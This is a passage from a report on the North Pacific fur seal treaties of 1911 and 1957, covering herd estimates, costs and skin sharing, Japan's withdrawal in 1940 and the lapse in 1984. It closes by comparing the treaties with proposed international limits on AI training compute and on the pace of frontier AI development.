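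Science probably mattered less directly, by giving governments reason to expect the herd to grow once pelagic sealing stopped. If British and Japanese officials had expected it to stay at its 1910 size, they would have had much less reason to accept 15% of future skins. The figure of 100 in the worked example is a forecast, and the share was attractive only to governments that believed it.

### What evidence would settle the question?

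Private records of the negotiations would help explain why each government signed. If British ministers discussed new findings about the seals shortly before accepting the deal, the scientific explanation would look stronger. If they mainly discussed the falling value of the Canadian fleet, the depletion of the herd would look like the better explanation. Evidence of American threats over tariffs or other disputes would suggest that power mattered more than the treaty's terms indicate.

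The years of the American suspension are the most useful for explaining why Japan complied. Japan had already received its advance and was getting only $10,000 a year. That income alone gave it little reason to keep its ships at home. Japanese government papers might show whether officials were waiting for larger shares later, worried about losing the London market, or had no ships ready to go.

The best test of the trade ban would be to compare the prices of similar skins with and without an official mark. Both were equally useful to a furrier, so any difference in price would mostly reflect the difficulty of selling illegal skins. If unmarked skins sold in Paris or Tokyo for a small fraction of the London price, closing the market was a serious punishment. If they sold for nearly as much, Barrett's explanation would lose its most important part, and the patrols, the long voyage or Japan's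 hopes for the herd would have to be the reason the ships stayed home.

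## What did the convention achieve for the seals and the governments?

The number of pups born each year on the Pribilofs rose more than sixfold while the Convention was in force. The financial results were less impressive. In the mid-1920s the United States was losing money on the seals, while Britain and Japan received their shares without paying any of the costs.

### How many seals were there?

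The first reliable figure comes from the summer of 1912, when the investigator George Clark counted the pups on every Pribilof rookery. Scheffer, Fiscus and Todd (1984), in *History of Scientific Study and Management of the Alaskan Fur Seal*, report that he found 81,984. Pups are easier to count than adults because they stay on shore while their mothers feed at sea.

Officials worked out the rest of the herd from the pups. They assumed one breeding female for each pup, then added the adult males they had counted and estimates for the younger seals. Bower (1945), in *The Fur-Seal Industry of the Pribilof Islands, Alaska*, lists the official totals for each year, including these:

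| Year | Official total | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 132,279 | Estimate |
| 1911 | 123,600 | Estimate, probably too low |
| 1912 | 215,738 | Count of all pups |
| 1917 | 468,692 | Count of pups on 11 of 22 rookeries |
| 1922 | 604,962 | Count of nearly all pups |
| 1926 | 761,281 | Projection |
| 1930 | 1,045,101 | Projection |
| 1937 | 1,839,119 | Projection |
| 1940 | about 2.2 million | Projection |
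| 1941 | about 2.3 million | Projection |

The apparent jump of 75% between 1911 and 1912 came from better counting, since the herd could not have grown that fast.

In 1914 the Secretary of Commerce sent three zoologists to the islands, none of whom had taken part in the long dispute over the seals. Canada and Japan sent observers too, although the Convention gave them no right to inspect the islands. The zoologists set out a method for calculating the size of the herd, which officials used with little change until the late 1940s. For most of that time no biologist worked on the islands, and managers, storekeepers and schoolteachers did the counting.

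After 1922 there were too many pups to count, so officials assumed their number grew by about 8% a year. Roppel (1984), in *Management of Northern Fur Seals on the Pribilof Islands, Alaska, 1786-1981*, notes that the real rate fell below 8% after 1930, but officials kept using the old rate to calculate their totals.

The number of skins was an early warning sign. From 1932, workers took every three-year-old male that turned up in the drives and stopped early enough in the season to leave some for breeding, so the catch should have grown roughly in line with the herd. Between 1933 and 1937, the official herd total rose by 39%, but the number of skins rose by only 1%.

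In 1940 Victor Scheffer, a government biologist, counted the pups at one rookery with the help of Aleuts who remembered the method used in 1924. They found about 3,250 living pups and 196 dead ones, while the official calculation gave 1,200 living and 10 dead. The calculation was too low for this rookery, although it was too high for the whole herd.

Officials kept using the method until 1947. In 1944 the Secretary of the Interior announced that the herd had 2,945,663 seals and was worth well over $100 million (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service press release, 1944).

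Scheffer and colleagues estimate that about 530,000 pups were born each year when the herd stopped growing, around 1940. That is six and a half times the 1912 count, which implies growth of about 7% a year. If pups made up the same share of the herd as in 1912, the herd numbered about 1.4 million, close to the peak of 1.5 million given in NOAA Fisheries' *1961 Alaska Fur Seal Investigations* (1961).

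Even these totals are rough, because they were estimated by assuming one female per pup. Biologists found in the 1950s that only about 60% of females were pregnant in a given year, so the totals left out many females and the pup counts are the better measure of growth.

Most of the other figures in circulation come from the same official series. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Matsudaira) to the Secretary of State* (July 1926), Matsudaira wrote that the seals had increased from about 140,000 to about 840,000 under the Convention and were now damaging Japan's fisheries. His first number is close to the American estimates for 1910 and 1911, but his second is about 79,000 higher than the American total for 1926. He gave no source. He may have included the Russian and Japanese herds, but those were probably too small to explain the whole difference.

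According to Barrett, the herd tripled by 1917 and reached two million by 1940. It did triple by 1917 if measured from the low estimates of 1910 or 1911, but it only slightly more than doubled from 1912. The two million figure matches the inflated projections.

### Was it the ban at sea or the suspension on land?

In August 1912, eight months after the ban at sea took effect, Congress suspended commercial killing on the islands for five years. NOAA credits the suspension with allowing the herd to regenerate.

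The official totals seem to support this, since they rose by 117% in the five years after 1912 and by only 29% in the five years after 1917. But the suspension spared young males, so it would have raised the total even if it had no effect on breeding. The average number of females with each breeding male fell from 60 in 1912 to 26 in 1917, so the number of breeding males more than doubled.

Pup numbers are a better test. They rose by an average of about 6.5% a year from 1912 to 1914, during the suspension. The Alaska Fisheries Science Center's *Northern Fur Seals* derives a rate of about 8% a year from the counts of 1916 and 1922. Workers were killing males again for most of that period and took 34,890 skins in 1918 alone. Pup numbers therefore grew at least as fast after killing resumed.

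There was some case for sparing a few more males in 1912. One of the 1914 zoologists, George Parker, thought 30 to 40 females for each breeding male was natural, and the herd had far more. But he and his two colleagues still recommended killing the surplus males, and the Secretary of Commerce ignored them. Scheffer and colleagues call the suspension a "management error."

The ban on sealing at sea made a much clearer difference. Riley (1967), in *Fur Seal Industry of the Pribilof Islands, 1786-1965*, gives the catch from the American herd at sea as 12,671 in 1911 and 205 in 1912. Indigenous hunters, whom the Convention exempted, later took more, with a peak of 6,509 in 1925. That was far above the Coast Guard's later estimate of about 1,200 a year, but still less than 1% of the official figure for the herd's size.

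Fewer pups also died on shore. In 1908 and 1909 about 7% to 8% of the pups on St. Paul, the larger of the two main islands, died early in the season. In 1912 only 1.25% had died by 22 August. Pups whose mothers had died at sea usually starved later in the summer, so fewer deaths among mothers would not fully account for this drop. Scheffer and colleagues could not explain why the early deaths fell so sharply.

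### What would have happened without a treaty?

The herd was still shrinking in 1910 and 1911, and without the convention it would probably have kept shrinking for a while. At the growth rate it achieved under protection, a herd with 82,000 breeding females would gain about 5,700 in a year. If 60% of the seals that sealers took at sea in 1911 were female, they killed about 7,600 females, not counting those that sank or escaped wounded.

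These numbers are close enough that a moderate fall in the catch could have stopped the decline. Riley writes that the slaughter would have ended only when sealing became unprofitable. But the price of skins rose steeply after 1911, so owners could have made money from a much smaller herd. The herd would most likely have survived but been worth little, as the experts of 1897 had described.

The Convention also protected the Russian herd at sea, but it did much less for that herd because Russia could not look after it. When the naturalist Leonhard Stejneger visited the Commander Islands in 1922, the herd had fallen to about 18,000 seals, and a report the next year put it at 12,562. Scheffer and colleagues mainly blame sealing at sea. That explains how the herd became so small, but not why it failed to recover in the eleven years after the ban, when the American herd was growing quickly. Revolution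 and civil war had left the islands with little effective government, so people may have killed too many seals on land, or poached them at sea without meeting a patrol.

### Who made money?

In the late 1920s, when Japan was pressing for changes to the Convention, the US Secretary of State gave the Japanese ambassador a summary of what the seals had cost. Johnson, in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State (Johnson)*, recorded the totals for the fiscal years 1923 to 1927:

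| Government | Result over five years |
|---|---|
| United States | Net loss of $780,872.30 |
| Britain (for Canada) | Credit of $273,038.46 |
| Japan | Credit of $273,038.46 |

The Secretary said the arrangement had improved the herd but "had not profited the American Government otherwise." He was trying to persuade Japan to leave the Convention alone, so he had a reason to understate the American gains. The memorandum does not break down the costs. If the loss included the foreign shares, the United States would still have lost about $235,000 without them.

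This counts against the view that the United States joined for profit, but it doesn't refute it, because a government can sign a treaty to make money and then be disappointed. The relevant evidence is what officials expected in 1911, and the head of the Bureau of Fisheries was soon predicting more than $9 million in skins by 1926.

The five years from 1923 to 1927 were also early ones, when workers took an average of about 20,000 skins a year, compared with 65,263 in 1940. By 1944 sealing had brought the Treasury more than $10 million, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service. That is the total before subtracting the cost of patrols and of running the islands, and it may include rent from the companies that leased the islands before 1910.

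The fair comparison is with what the United States would have earned without a treaty. Before 1911, it was already spending more on the seals than it received from them, and the herd was shrinking. The Convention at least allowed the herd to grow.

Canada did well by comparison. Its credits averaged about $55,000 a year. The company that owned nearly all of Canada's sealing ships had averaged an operating balance of about $40,000 from 1902 to 1905. A dollar bought much less by the 1920s, but Canada no longer had to send out any ships.

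London's fur trade lost the American business. Ernest Poland, whose firm led the world in processing sealskins, advised the British ambassador during the 1911 negotiations and wanted wording that would favor the London auctions. Britain accepted the treaty, which enlarged the supply of skins, without that wording. Poland's son recalled that his father came home furious, saying that the trade in London was finished. The last London sale of Pribilof skins took place in January 1913, and the work moved to St. Louis.

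### The people who did the killing

The Unangan, whom the Russians called Aleuts, did most of the killing and skinning on the Pribilofs. The Russian-American Company had forcibly moved their ancestors there from the Aleutian Islands to hunt seals, according to the National Park Service. The Convention divided the skins among governments and gave these workers no share.

Until 1910 the company that leased the sealing rights owned much of the property on the islands, including the workers' homes. The government then bought the company's property and took responsibility for the sealing and the welfare of the two villages. Some of the seal service's losses in the 1920s may therefore have come from supporting the villages.

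This arrangement gave the government great power over the islanders. Its agents supervised their work, and nobody could land or stay on the islands without official permission except in an emergency. Islanders who disliked the terms had no other sealing company to work for, and outside employers could not freely come to offer them jobs.

In June 1942, eight months after the Convention ended, military authorities moved the islanders because of the war to Funter Bay in southeastern Alaska, where they lived in the buildings of an abandoned cannery and an abandoned mine. The government resumed sealing in 1943 and took 117,164 skins that year, but it did not return the communities to the islands until 1944. Congress approved restitution for the removal in 1988.

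### The herd today

Since 1988, the United States has classified the Pribilof seals and the smaller colonies grouped with them as depleted, a legal category for marine mammals whose numbers have fallen below a healthy level. Government assessments in the early 2020s put the population at a little over 600,000, less than half its peak but nearly three times the 1912 total.

The government's killing of females between 1956 and 1968 explains part of the decline. Managers had predicted that the smaller herd would yield 55,000 to 60,000 males a year, but the yield fell to an average of 27,347 a year between 1972 and 1981. Hunting at sea does not explain the decline, since Riley knew of no commercial sealing of this herd at sea after 1954.

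The herd should have recovered after the killing of females stopped, as it had after 1911. Commercial killing of males then ended too, on St. George in 1973 and on St. Paul in 1984. According to the Alaska Fisheries Science Center's *Fur seal harvest on St. Paul Island*, the islanders have killed fewer than 2,000 seals a year for their own use since 1986, too few to account for a decline of this size.

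In 1984, Roppel listed predators, disease, bad weather and hookworms as suspected but unproven causes. He gave more weight to two effects of commercial fishing: foreign fleets were depleting the seals' food, and seals were getting caught in discarded nets and other debris.

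## Why did the convention end in 1941, and its successor in 1984?

Japan had asked for changes to the 1911 Convention since 1926, and ended it lawfully by giving a year's notice. The treaty that replaced it in 1957 expired in 1984 because the US Senate did not approve an extension.

### Easier to leave than to change

Article 16 committed the four governments to the Convention for fifteen years. After that, it would continue until one of them gave the others twelve months' written notice. Notice could first be given on 15 December 1925, so the Convention could not end before 15 December 1926. The British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, explained this to Parliament in February 1926, when a member assumed that the agreement would expire that December (Hansard (1926)).

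One government's notice would end the Convention for all four, not just for the government that sent it.

Any party could also ask for a conference to extend or change the Convention, but any change needed everyone's agreement. If the other governments liked the existing terms, an unhappy member could only put up with them or end the whole arrangement by leaving, which needed no one else's consent.

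### Japan complains about its fish

On 5 January 1926, three weeks after it gained the right to give notice of termination, Japan asked for a conference. It said the growing number of seals was damaging its fisheries.

Joseph Grew, the US Under Secretary of State, told a Japanese diplomat named Sawada that the United States could not sign a treaty with the Soviet government, which it did not recognize. Grew accepted that Article 16 entitled Japan to ask for a conference, but he hoped Japan would wait and explain what changes it wanted. He kept notes of this and later meetings, each headed *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Grew) of a Conversation*.

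Sawada said that the Americans were in an awkward position, since any member could now end the Convention. He asked whether the United States could attend a conference and let the other three governments sign the result. Grew replied that every interested government should sign any agreement on the seals, so it would be better not to meet.

Japan then cited as a precedent a 1924 international postal agreement that both the United States and the Soviet government had signed. Grew answered that this was an administrative arrangement, signed by officials from places that weren't independent countries, such as Korea and the Philippines.

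Japan also suggested a meeting of experts at which the American and Soviet delegates could treat each other as observers. The meeting would lead to two treaties, one without the Soviet Union and one without the United States. Grew objected that neither country's patrols would then have the power to arrest the other's sealers.

The Japanese ambassador, Matsudaira, replied in July that the same difficulty already existed under the 1911 Convention. He had a point, since an American officer who seized a Soviet ship would have had to hand it over to a government that the United States did not recognize.

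The Soviet government had accepted the Convention by a decree of 2 February 1926, less than a month after Japan's request. Grew used this as another argument for leaving the text unchanged, because a new conference might unsettle the Soviet commitment.

The United States also refused because it liked the existing terms. In a 1928 internal summary, Assistant Secretary of State Johnson listed the problem of Soviet recognition and then added that "we were pleased with the Convention in its present form." The United States recognized the Soviet government in 1933, but the four governments had still not revised the Convention when Japan gave notice in 1940. This suggests that American satisfaction with the terms mattered at least as much as the Soviet problem, although worsening relations with Japan would have made revision harder in the 1930s.

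### What Japan asked for in 1926

In his July memorandum, Matsudaira proposed allowing hunting at sea "under certain restrictions." If the United States refused, it would have to kill many more seals on the Pribilofs instead. Japan also wanted to discuss joint research, the division of the skins, a British share in the patrols and the rules for indigenous hunters.

Under both of the main options, the United States would have lost something it had fought for. One was to allow hunting at sea, which the Convention existed to prevent. The other was to give up the freedom, which it had paid for in 1911, to decide how many seals to kill on its own islands, or whether to kill any.

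Grew preferred small administrative changes. He suggested that Japan could reduce the Robben Island herd by killing more seals on land, which the Convention already allowed. Matsudaira believed that the fishermen wanted to kill the seals in the water.

The Japanese government was under pressure at home. In late 1926 Matsudaira asked for an American reply before the Diet (Japan's parliament) met, because members might take up the fishermen's cause. He also told Grew that the government had faced a good deal of criticism for signing the Convention.

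### Whose seals were eating the fish?

Matsudaira wrote that 400,000 seals now came to the waters near Japan and that 370,000 of them belonged to the Pribilof herd. If he was right, killing more seals on Robben Island would hardly reduce that number. His figure would mean that almost half of the Pribilof herd, by the official American count for 1926, crossed to the Asian side of the Pacific.

Grew, who admitted that he didn't know the technical side well, said in early 1926 that the Pribilof seals migrated along the American coast and did not reach Japan. By 1928 the Secretary of State was telling the ambassador that American experts were "quite certain" of this. The Secretary added that the seals were no threat to commercial fish, since profitable fisheries operated right next to the rookeries.

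Neither government made a strong case in these exchanges. Matsudaira did not explain where his numbers came from. The Secretary's argument about fisheries near the rookeries was also weak, because a fishery can make money even if seals eat some of its fish, and conditions in Japanese waters might have been different.

Later research did not fully support either side. NOAA's *Final Environmental Impact Statement on the Interim Convention* (1980) reported that fur seals ate herring, salmon, mackerel, pollock and other fish that people also caught, but that their effect on commercial fisheries remained uncertain. *The roles of subnational and non-state actors in environmental governance*, Lomaeva's 2024 doctoral thesis on the seal treaties, reports that from the 1950s Japanese and Soviet experts took part in joint studies of how much the herds mixed at sea and how much the seals depended on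 fish near Hokkaido.

The 1911 Convention had no scientific body that could study the seals' migration and diet in the 1920s. In November 1926 the United States offered to study them together with Japan. Japan accepted, but asked the Americans to invite British and Soviet experts as well.

Japan and the United States wanted the study for different purposes. Japan intended to use the findings at a conference on revising the Convention, and it wanted all four governments to take part in the study so that nobody would dispute the facts later. Johnson and the US Commissioner of Fisheries wanted to consider only what could be done under the existing Convention, and saw no need to involve the other two governments. Britain did not want to send anyone and suggested asking the Canadians.

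By 1928 they were still arguing about whom to invite. The Japanese ambassador warned the Secretary of State that public pressure might lead Japan to withdraw, and that its sealers would then start hunting. The Secretary said he would gladly help if Japan would say frankly what it wanted. The ambassador agreed that Japan had not yet done so, although Matsudaira had delivered a list of proposals two years earlier. Perhaps neither man thought the list was Japan's full position.

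Japan was still interested in the seals' route in 1937, when it asked to send a research ship, the *Hakuho Maru*, to three harbors in the Aleutian Islands. According to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Japanese Ambassador (Saito)*, the ship was to investigate how seals returned from the Asian side.

The United States organized its own expedition in August 1941, when the Convention had two months left. Congress provided special funding for scientists to follow the Pribilof herd to sea and study its diet, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service said negotiators needed the data. The two governments had discussed much the same research fifteen years earlier.

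### Japan gives notice

Japan's foreign minister, Yosuke Matsuoka, gave notice on 23 October 1940. Grew, by then the American ambassador in Tokyo, sent a translation to Washington in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1940).

Matsuoka offered to negotiate a new agreement on very different terms:

- Countries could hunt seals at sea, perhaps within agreed areas.
- Each country would decide for itself how to manage killing on land.
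- The governments would aim for a total of 850,000 seals in the whole North Pacific.
- They would no longer share the skins.
- They would exchange figures on their herds and catches, and arrange an investigation or consultation if any of them proposed one.
- The agreement would last ten years, and the parties would decide in the final year whether to continue it.

Reaching the target of 850,000 would have meant cutting the herd by more than 60%, based on the official American estimate of about 2.2 million seals on the Pribilofs alone in 1940. That estimate was too high, but even a more realistic total of 1.4 million implies a cut of about 40%, before counting the Russian and Japanese herds.

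Keeping 850,000 seals was also a strange solution to the fishing problem. In 1926 Japan had complained that about 840,000 seals were already doing serious damage. Fourteen years later it proposed to keep slightly more. It may have offered the number as a compromise, or wanted enough seals to support a sealing industry.

Under these terms Japan would also give up its share of the American skins, which was then at its largest. Its 15% of the 1940 kill came to about 9,800 skins, roughly three-quarters of what its fleet had caught at sea in 1911.

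Japan gave up the side payments in 1940, when they were at their highest, measured in skins. This counts against the theory that the payments kept Japan in the Convention. They may have helped for a while, since Japan waited almost fifteen years after it could first have given notice.

### Fish, profit or politics?

Grew had no inside information about Japan's motives, but in another telegram, which reached Washington on 3 June 1941, he mentioned two possibilities. Japan might be retaliating because the United States had ended the two countries' commercial treaty, having given notice in July 1939. Or it might expect its sealers to make large profits from a herd that had been off limits for thirty years. But he also reminded Washington that Japan had for many years given the same reasons for wanting a revision.

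So Japan did not invent the complaint about fish in 1940 as an excuse to leave. But if fish had been its only concern, it would not have mattered who killed the extra seals. Japan had been willing in 1926 to consider having the Americans kill more of them on land, but in 1940 the first item on its list was the right to hunt at sea.

That change fits the interests of the sealing companies. Lomaeva concludes that their lobbying was one of the main reasons the Convention ended. The companies petitioned the government and argued their case in fisheries journals, and many members of parliament had invested in the business. Lomaeva also finds that the government listened to the companies only when their requests suited its other policies.

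In the early 1950s, Japan's sealing companies lobbied again, but this time the government refused to lift its ban on hunting at sea and negotiated a new treaty instead. Japan was in a much weaker position after the war, so its situation differed from 1941 in many ways. Still, the companies' wishes were clearly not enough by themselves to change government policy.

Fishermen and sealers had wanted changes since at least the 1920s, so their demands cannot explain why Japan acted in October 1940. Japan's relations with the United States explain the timing better. The two countries' commercial treaty had lapsed in January, and in September Japan had signed an alliance with Germany and Italy. The Japanese government had less to lose by annoying Washington and could be less sure of receiving payments that depended on American officials. This is an inference from the timing, and Japanese cabinet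 papers might show whether ministers thought this way.

### Would closed markets have held Japan back?

Grew thought American import rules might still limit the hunting after the Convention ended, because they would probably keep skins taken at sea out of the American market. He assumed the Japanese government knew this. Without American buyers, he reasoned, profits "would not be excessive." But he admitted that the embassy could not tell how much the fur and other products were worth inside Japan.

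The threat did not stop Japan from leaving or people from preparing to hunt. In the same telegram, Grew passed on a news agency report that a government fisheries station in Nagasaki was planning "extensive sealing operations" from Karafuto, Japan's half of Sakhalin, to Alaska. A Tokyo newspaper reported that the crews would try catching seals in nets.

According to the newspaper, only people from four prefectures in northeastern Japan had hunted seals until then. It is unclear whether these people were the old fleet, hunters of other kinds of seals, or people breaking the Convention, and Grew did not comment on it.

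The Convention ended on 23 October 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor less than seven weeks later. The war makes it impossible to know how many ships would have gone sealing in peacetime with the American market closed.

### The gap between the treaties

The United States and Canada soon made an arrangement of their own by exchanging diplomatic notes on 8 and 19 December 1942, according to the State Department's *Agreement between the United States and Canada regarding fur seals* (1942). They modified this provisional agreement in 1947 while waiting for a wider treaty.

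An agreement between these two could not restrain Japanese or Soviet ships. The partial agreements of the 1890s had a similar gap, but the war and then Japan's own ban made this one less dangerous.

### The 1957 convention

Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States signed the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals* in Washington on 9 February 1957. It kept the main bargain of 1911. The four governments banned commercial hunting at sea, and the United States and the Soviet Union each gave 15% of their skins to Canada and 15% to Japan.

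The biggest change was in how the governments handled disagreements about the seals. They set up the North Pacific Fur Seal Commission, with one member from each country, to plan joint research and recommend how many seals to kill on land. Among other things, the scientists had to find out where each herd spent the winter, how the seals affected commercial fish catches, and how commercial fishing affected the seals. Japan and the United States had argued about the first two in the 1920s.

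The table compares the three sets of terms. The column for 1957 includes later amendments.

| | 1911 Convention | Japan's proposal of 1940 | 1957 convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hunting at sea | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Target for the herds | None | 850,000 seals in total | The size that gives the largest lasting harvest |
| Skins from the American herd | 30% to Canada and Japan | No sharing | 30% to Canada and Japan |
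| Joint research | None required | If a member proposed it | Required every year |
| Duration | Continues until a member gives notice | Ten years, then a decision | Expires unless the members extend it |

The commission could act only by unanimous vote. Only the countries that received skins from a herd could vote on how many of its seals to kill, and the result was just a recommendation. A government could therefore block or ignore advice it disliked.

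Scientists could kill up to 4,700 seals a year at sea, from ships that their governments owned or chartered. The country doing the research kept the skins. This let researchers study seals far from land while keeping private sealers out of the business.

The rules on boarding ships were also more detailed than in 1911. An officer with reasonable suspicion could search any vessel equipped for fishing or hunting at sea, but had to show its captain a certificate in English, Japanese and Russian if asked. As before, only the ship's own government could put anyone on trial, but it now had to tell the other governments within three months what punishment it had imposed. Under the 1911 Convention, they might never have learned that a court had let a poacher off lightly.

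Japan still wanted some hunting at sea. The four governments asked the commission to study whether they could safely allow it, and they kept moving the deadline for an answer. The *Protocol Amending And Extending The Interim Convention*, signed in 1976, set the deadline at the end of the treaty's twenty-first year, and the *Protocol Amending the Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals* (1980) moved it to the twenty-fifth. These delays let Japan maintain its claim while the ban stayed in place. Lomaeva reports that the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to commercial hunting at sea.

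The 1976 changes also added research on how human changes to the environment affected the seals, and gave any member that wanted to discuss amendments the right to a meeting within 90 days. In 1926 the United States had been able to put off such a meeting indefinitely.

### Why the treaty lapsed in 1984

The 1957 convention had a fixed term, so the governments had to keep extending it. They did so in 1963, 1969, 1976 and 1980, as Reagan (1985) told the Senate.

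The four governments initialed a protocol to extend the treaty for four more years on 14 October 1980, the day it formally expired. While they waited for Japan and the United States to ratify the protocol, they informally agreed to act as if it were already in force (*The political economy of the Northern Fur Seal* (1981)).

By 1984, many Americans objected to killing seals for fur at all. The Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 had moved American policy away from managing seals mainly as a source of skins, but the 1957 convention was still committed to "the greatest harvest year after year."

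In 1980, NOAA considered ending the treaty but recommended extending it. It defended the killing of seals on land as humane and sustainable. It also expected that without the treaty, fishermen in Canada and Japan, who saw the seals as competitors, would press their governments to allow hunting at sea. NOAA warned that such hunting might kill more seals than workers were then killing on land.

Jobs were another consideration. About 80 of the 235 employed Aleut residents of the Pribilofs killed seals or processed their skins, and representatives of the islanders asked the government to continue the killing. The United States had little money at stake by this time. Skin sales brought the Treasury $842,811 in fiscal year 1979, while the government spent $4.2 million on the islands, including $444,000 in direct costs of the killing.

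NOAA also considered rewriting the treaty around the goal of the 1972 act, which was to keep each population healthy as part of its ecosystem. Canada and Japan opposed this in 1979, saying the existing system worked well. In 1981 the Soviet Union was willing to discuss it if the United States first wrote a report on the idea. NOAA concluded that the change had little or no chance for the time being, and that the United States could reduce its own kill under the existing terms if it needed to.

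On 12 October 1984, two days before the treaty was due to expire, the four governments signed the *1984 Protocol Amending the Interim Convention* to extend it until as late as October 1988. In a joint statement, they acknowledged concerns about the shrinking seal population, economic conditions and seals getting tangled in discarded fishing nets. They promised to review the treaty within two years after the protocol took effect.

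The protocol to extend the convention could take effect only if all four governments ratified it or agreed to apply it provisionally. Reagan asked the US Senate to approve it in March 1985. Alaska's state senate told Washington that the treaty, the killing of seals and the welfare of the Aleuts were "inextricably tied together" (Alaska Senate, *Relating to the Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*, 1985). But environmental groups persuaded the US Senate not to ratify another extension, according to Lomaeva. The Marine Mammal Commission, a US government agency, dates the treaty's expiry to 14 October 1984.

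The large hunts at sea that NOAA had feared do not seem to have followed. Lomaeva writes that neither Japan nor Russia has large-scale commercial sealing today. A weaker fur market may have helped prevent these hunts, as may coastal states' control over fishing out to 200 miles from shore. But seals regularly swim beyond that limit, so the law alone does not explain the absence of large hunts.

### Robust but not resilient?

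Oran Young, a political scientist who studies environmental agreements, treats the fur seal treaties as an example of collapse. In *Institutional dynamics*, Young (2009) calls an agreement *robust* if it can withstand pressure without changing, and *resilient* if it can adjust while keeping its basic character. In these terms, the fur seal agreements look robust but not resilient, because they survived for decades and then ended instead of adapting.

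Young argues that agreements often become more rigid with age while the pressures on them build, until a fairly small event can end them.

The 1911 Convention fits the first half of this description well. It survived a world war, the Russian Revolution, the American suspension of commercial killing and years in which two of its members had no diplomatic relations. The four governments never revised it, even though Japan began asking for changes fifteen years before it ended.

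It is less certain that a more flexible treaty would have kept Japan in. The Convention could have been adjusted to include joint research or a larger kill on land, but legalizing hunting at sea would have removed its main rule. The governments might therefore have satisfied the fishermen in the 1920s, but probably not the sealers. Even a treaty flexible enough for both might have ended in 1940 if Japan's wider break with the United States was the decisive reason it left.

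The label fits the 1957 convention less well, because its members adapted it over the 27 years it lasted. They added research, changed the boarding rules when countries extended their fishing zones, and postponed the argument over hunting at sea.

The parties could not easily change the use of skins as payment. If the United States stopped the commercial killing, as many Americans wanted, Canada and Japan would get nothing from the American herd. The 1911 Convention had provided for small cash payments in years without commercial killing, but the 1957 convention, as amended in 1976, did not. A cash payment might have let the United States end the killing and keep the ban on sealing at sea, although there is no sign that Congress would have paid for it.

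Young's terms can explain too much, because any agreement that lasts a long time and then ends can afterward be called robust but not resilient. The description is informative only if members had asked for workable changes and failed to get them. That happened in 1926, and to some extent in 1979, when Canada and Japan opposed the new American goal for the herd.

Young also recognizes that some agreements end because they have solved their problem. That may be partly true of the 1957 convention, because large-scale sealing at sea did not return. But the four governments signed an extension in 1984, so they did not think the problem was solved.

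Young suggests several remedies for rigidity, including making agreements come up for renewal at regular intervals, or even expire, so governments have to reconsider them. The 1957 convention had such a deadline, which made it easier to end. Under the 1911 rules, opponents in the United States would have had to persuade their government to give notice of termination. In 1984 they only had to keep the Senate from approving a protocol that the president and three other governments supported.

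## What would an AI agreement limit, and how does that differ from hunting seals?

The fur seal treaties restricted killing seals at sea, an act that anyone could recognize. Advocates of an international AI agreement have not settled on an equivalent. Three recent proposals would restrict how much computing goes into a model, the use of a new model to build the next one, and how far models may surpass people. Any parallels between these proposals and the Convention are inferences drawn from two separate literatures.

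### A limit on training

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. It wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI smarter than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to do it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit compute, the processing power used to train a model, which they count in arithmetic operations:

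| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10^22 | Unrestricted |

They offer these numbers as examples. They would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used in training. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would reach the monitoring threshold in about two weeks and the ban threshold in about four years. A small group could therefore evade the monitoring rule with a legal set of chips, but it would struggle to break the ban.

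The upper threshold would stop companies from training new frontier models, those at or near the highest capability yet reached. People could keep using existing models.

A limit on compute becomes weaker as researchers learn to build more capable AI with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. The Convention had no similar ban and did not need to stop people from designing better schooners.

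The United States and China would lead the agreement, which might last for decades. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped without restraining anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Members could respond to violations first with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, then with other, unspecified means. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this.

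### A wait before building the next model

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants companies to keep developing AI, but more slowly. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a US law rather than a treaty. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put outside evaluators inside the companies, and give the country ways to control the pace of development.

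It would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The aim is to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The company could presumably keep using older models in its research while it waited.

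Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He called the shorter wait a first step that the company might extend.

Critics think a delay of fourteen days for each generation of models is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations would follow once recursive self-improvement took off, so the delays would add 84 days. The wait that Amodei recommended would add 360 to 540 days, which is more useful but still much less than the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

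An American law would leave Chinese companies free to continue, much as the American sealing ban of 1897 left Canadians free to hunt. According to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

How long this would work depends on the size of the lead. If the lead is still about six months, two or three waits of 60 to 90 days could use it up in the worst case. A company would lose less than a day of progress for each day it waited, because it could keep working with older models.

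Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. But he considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

### A limit relative to people

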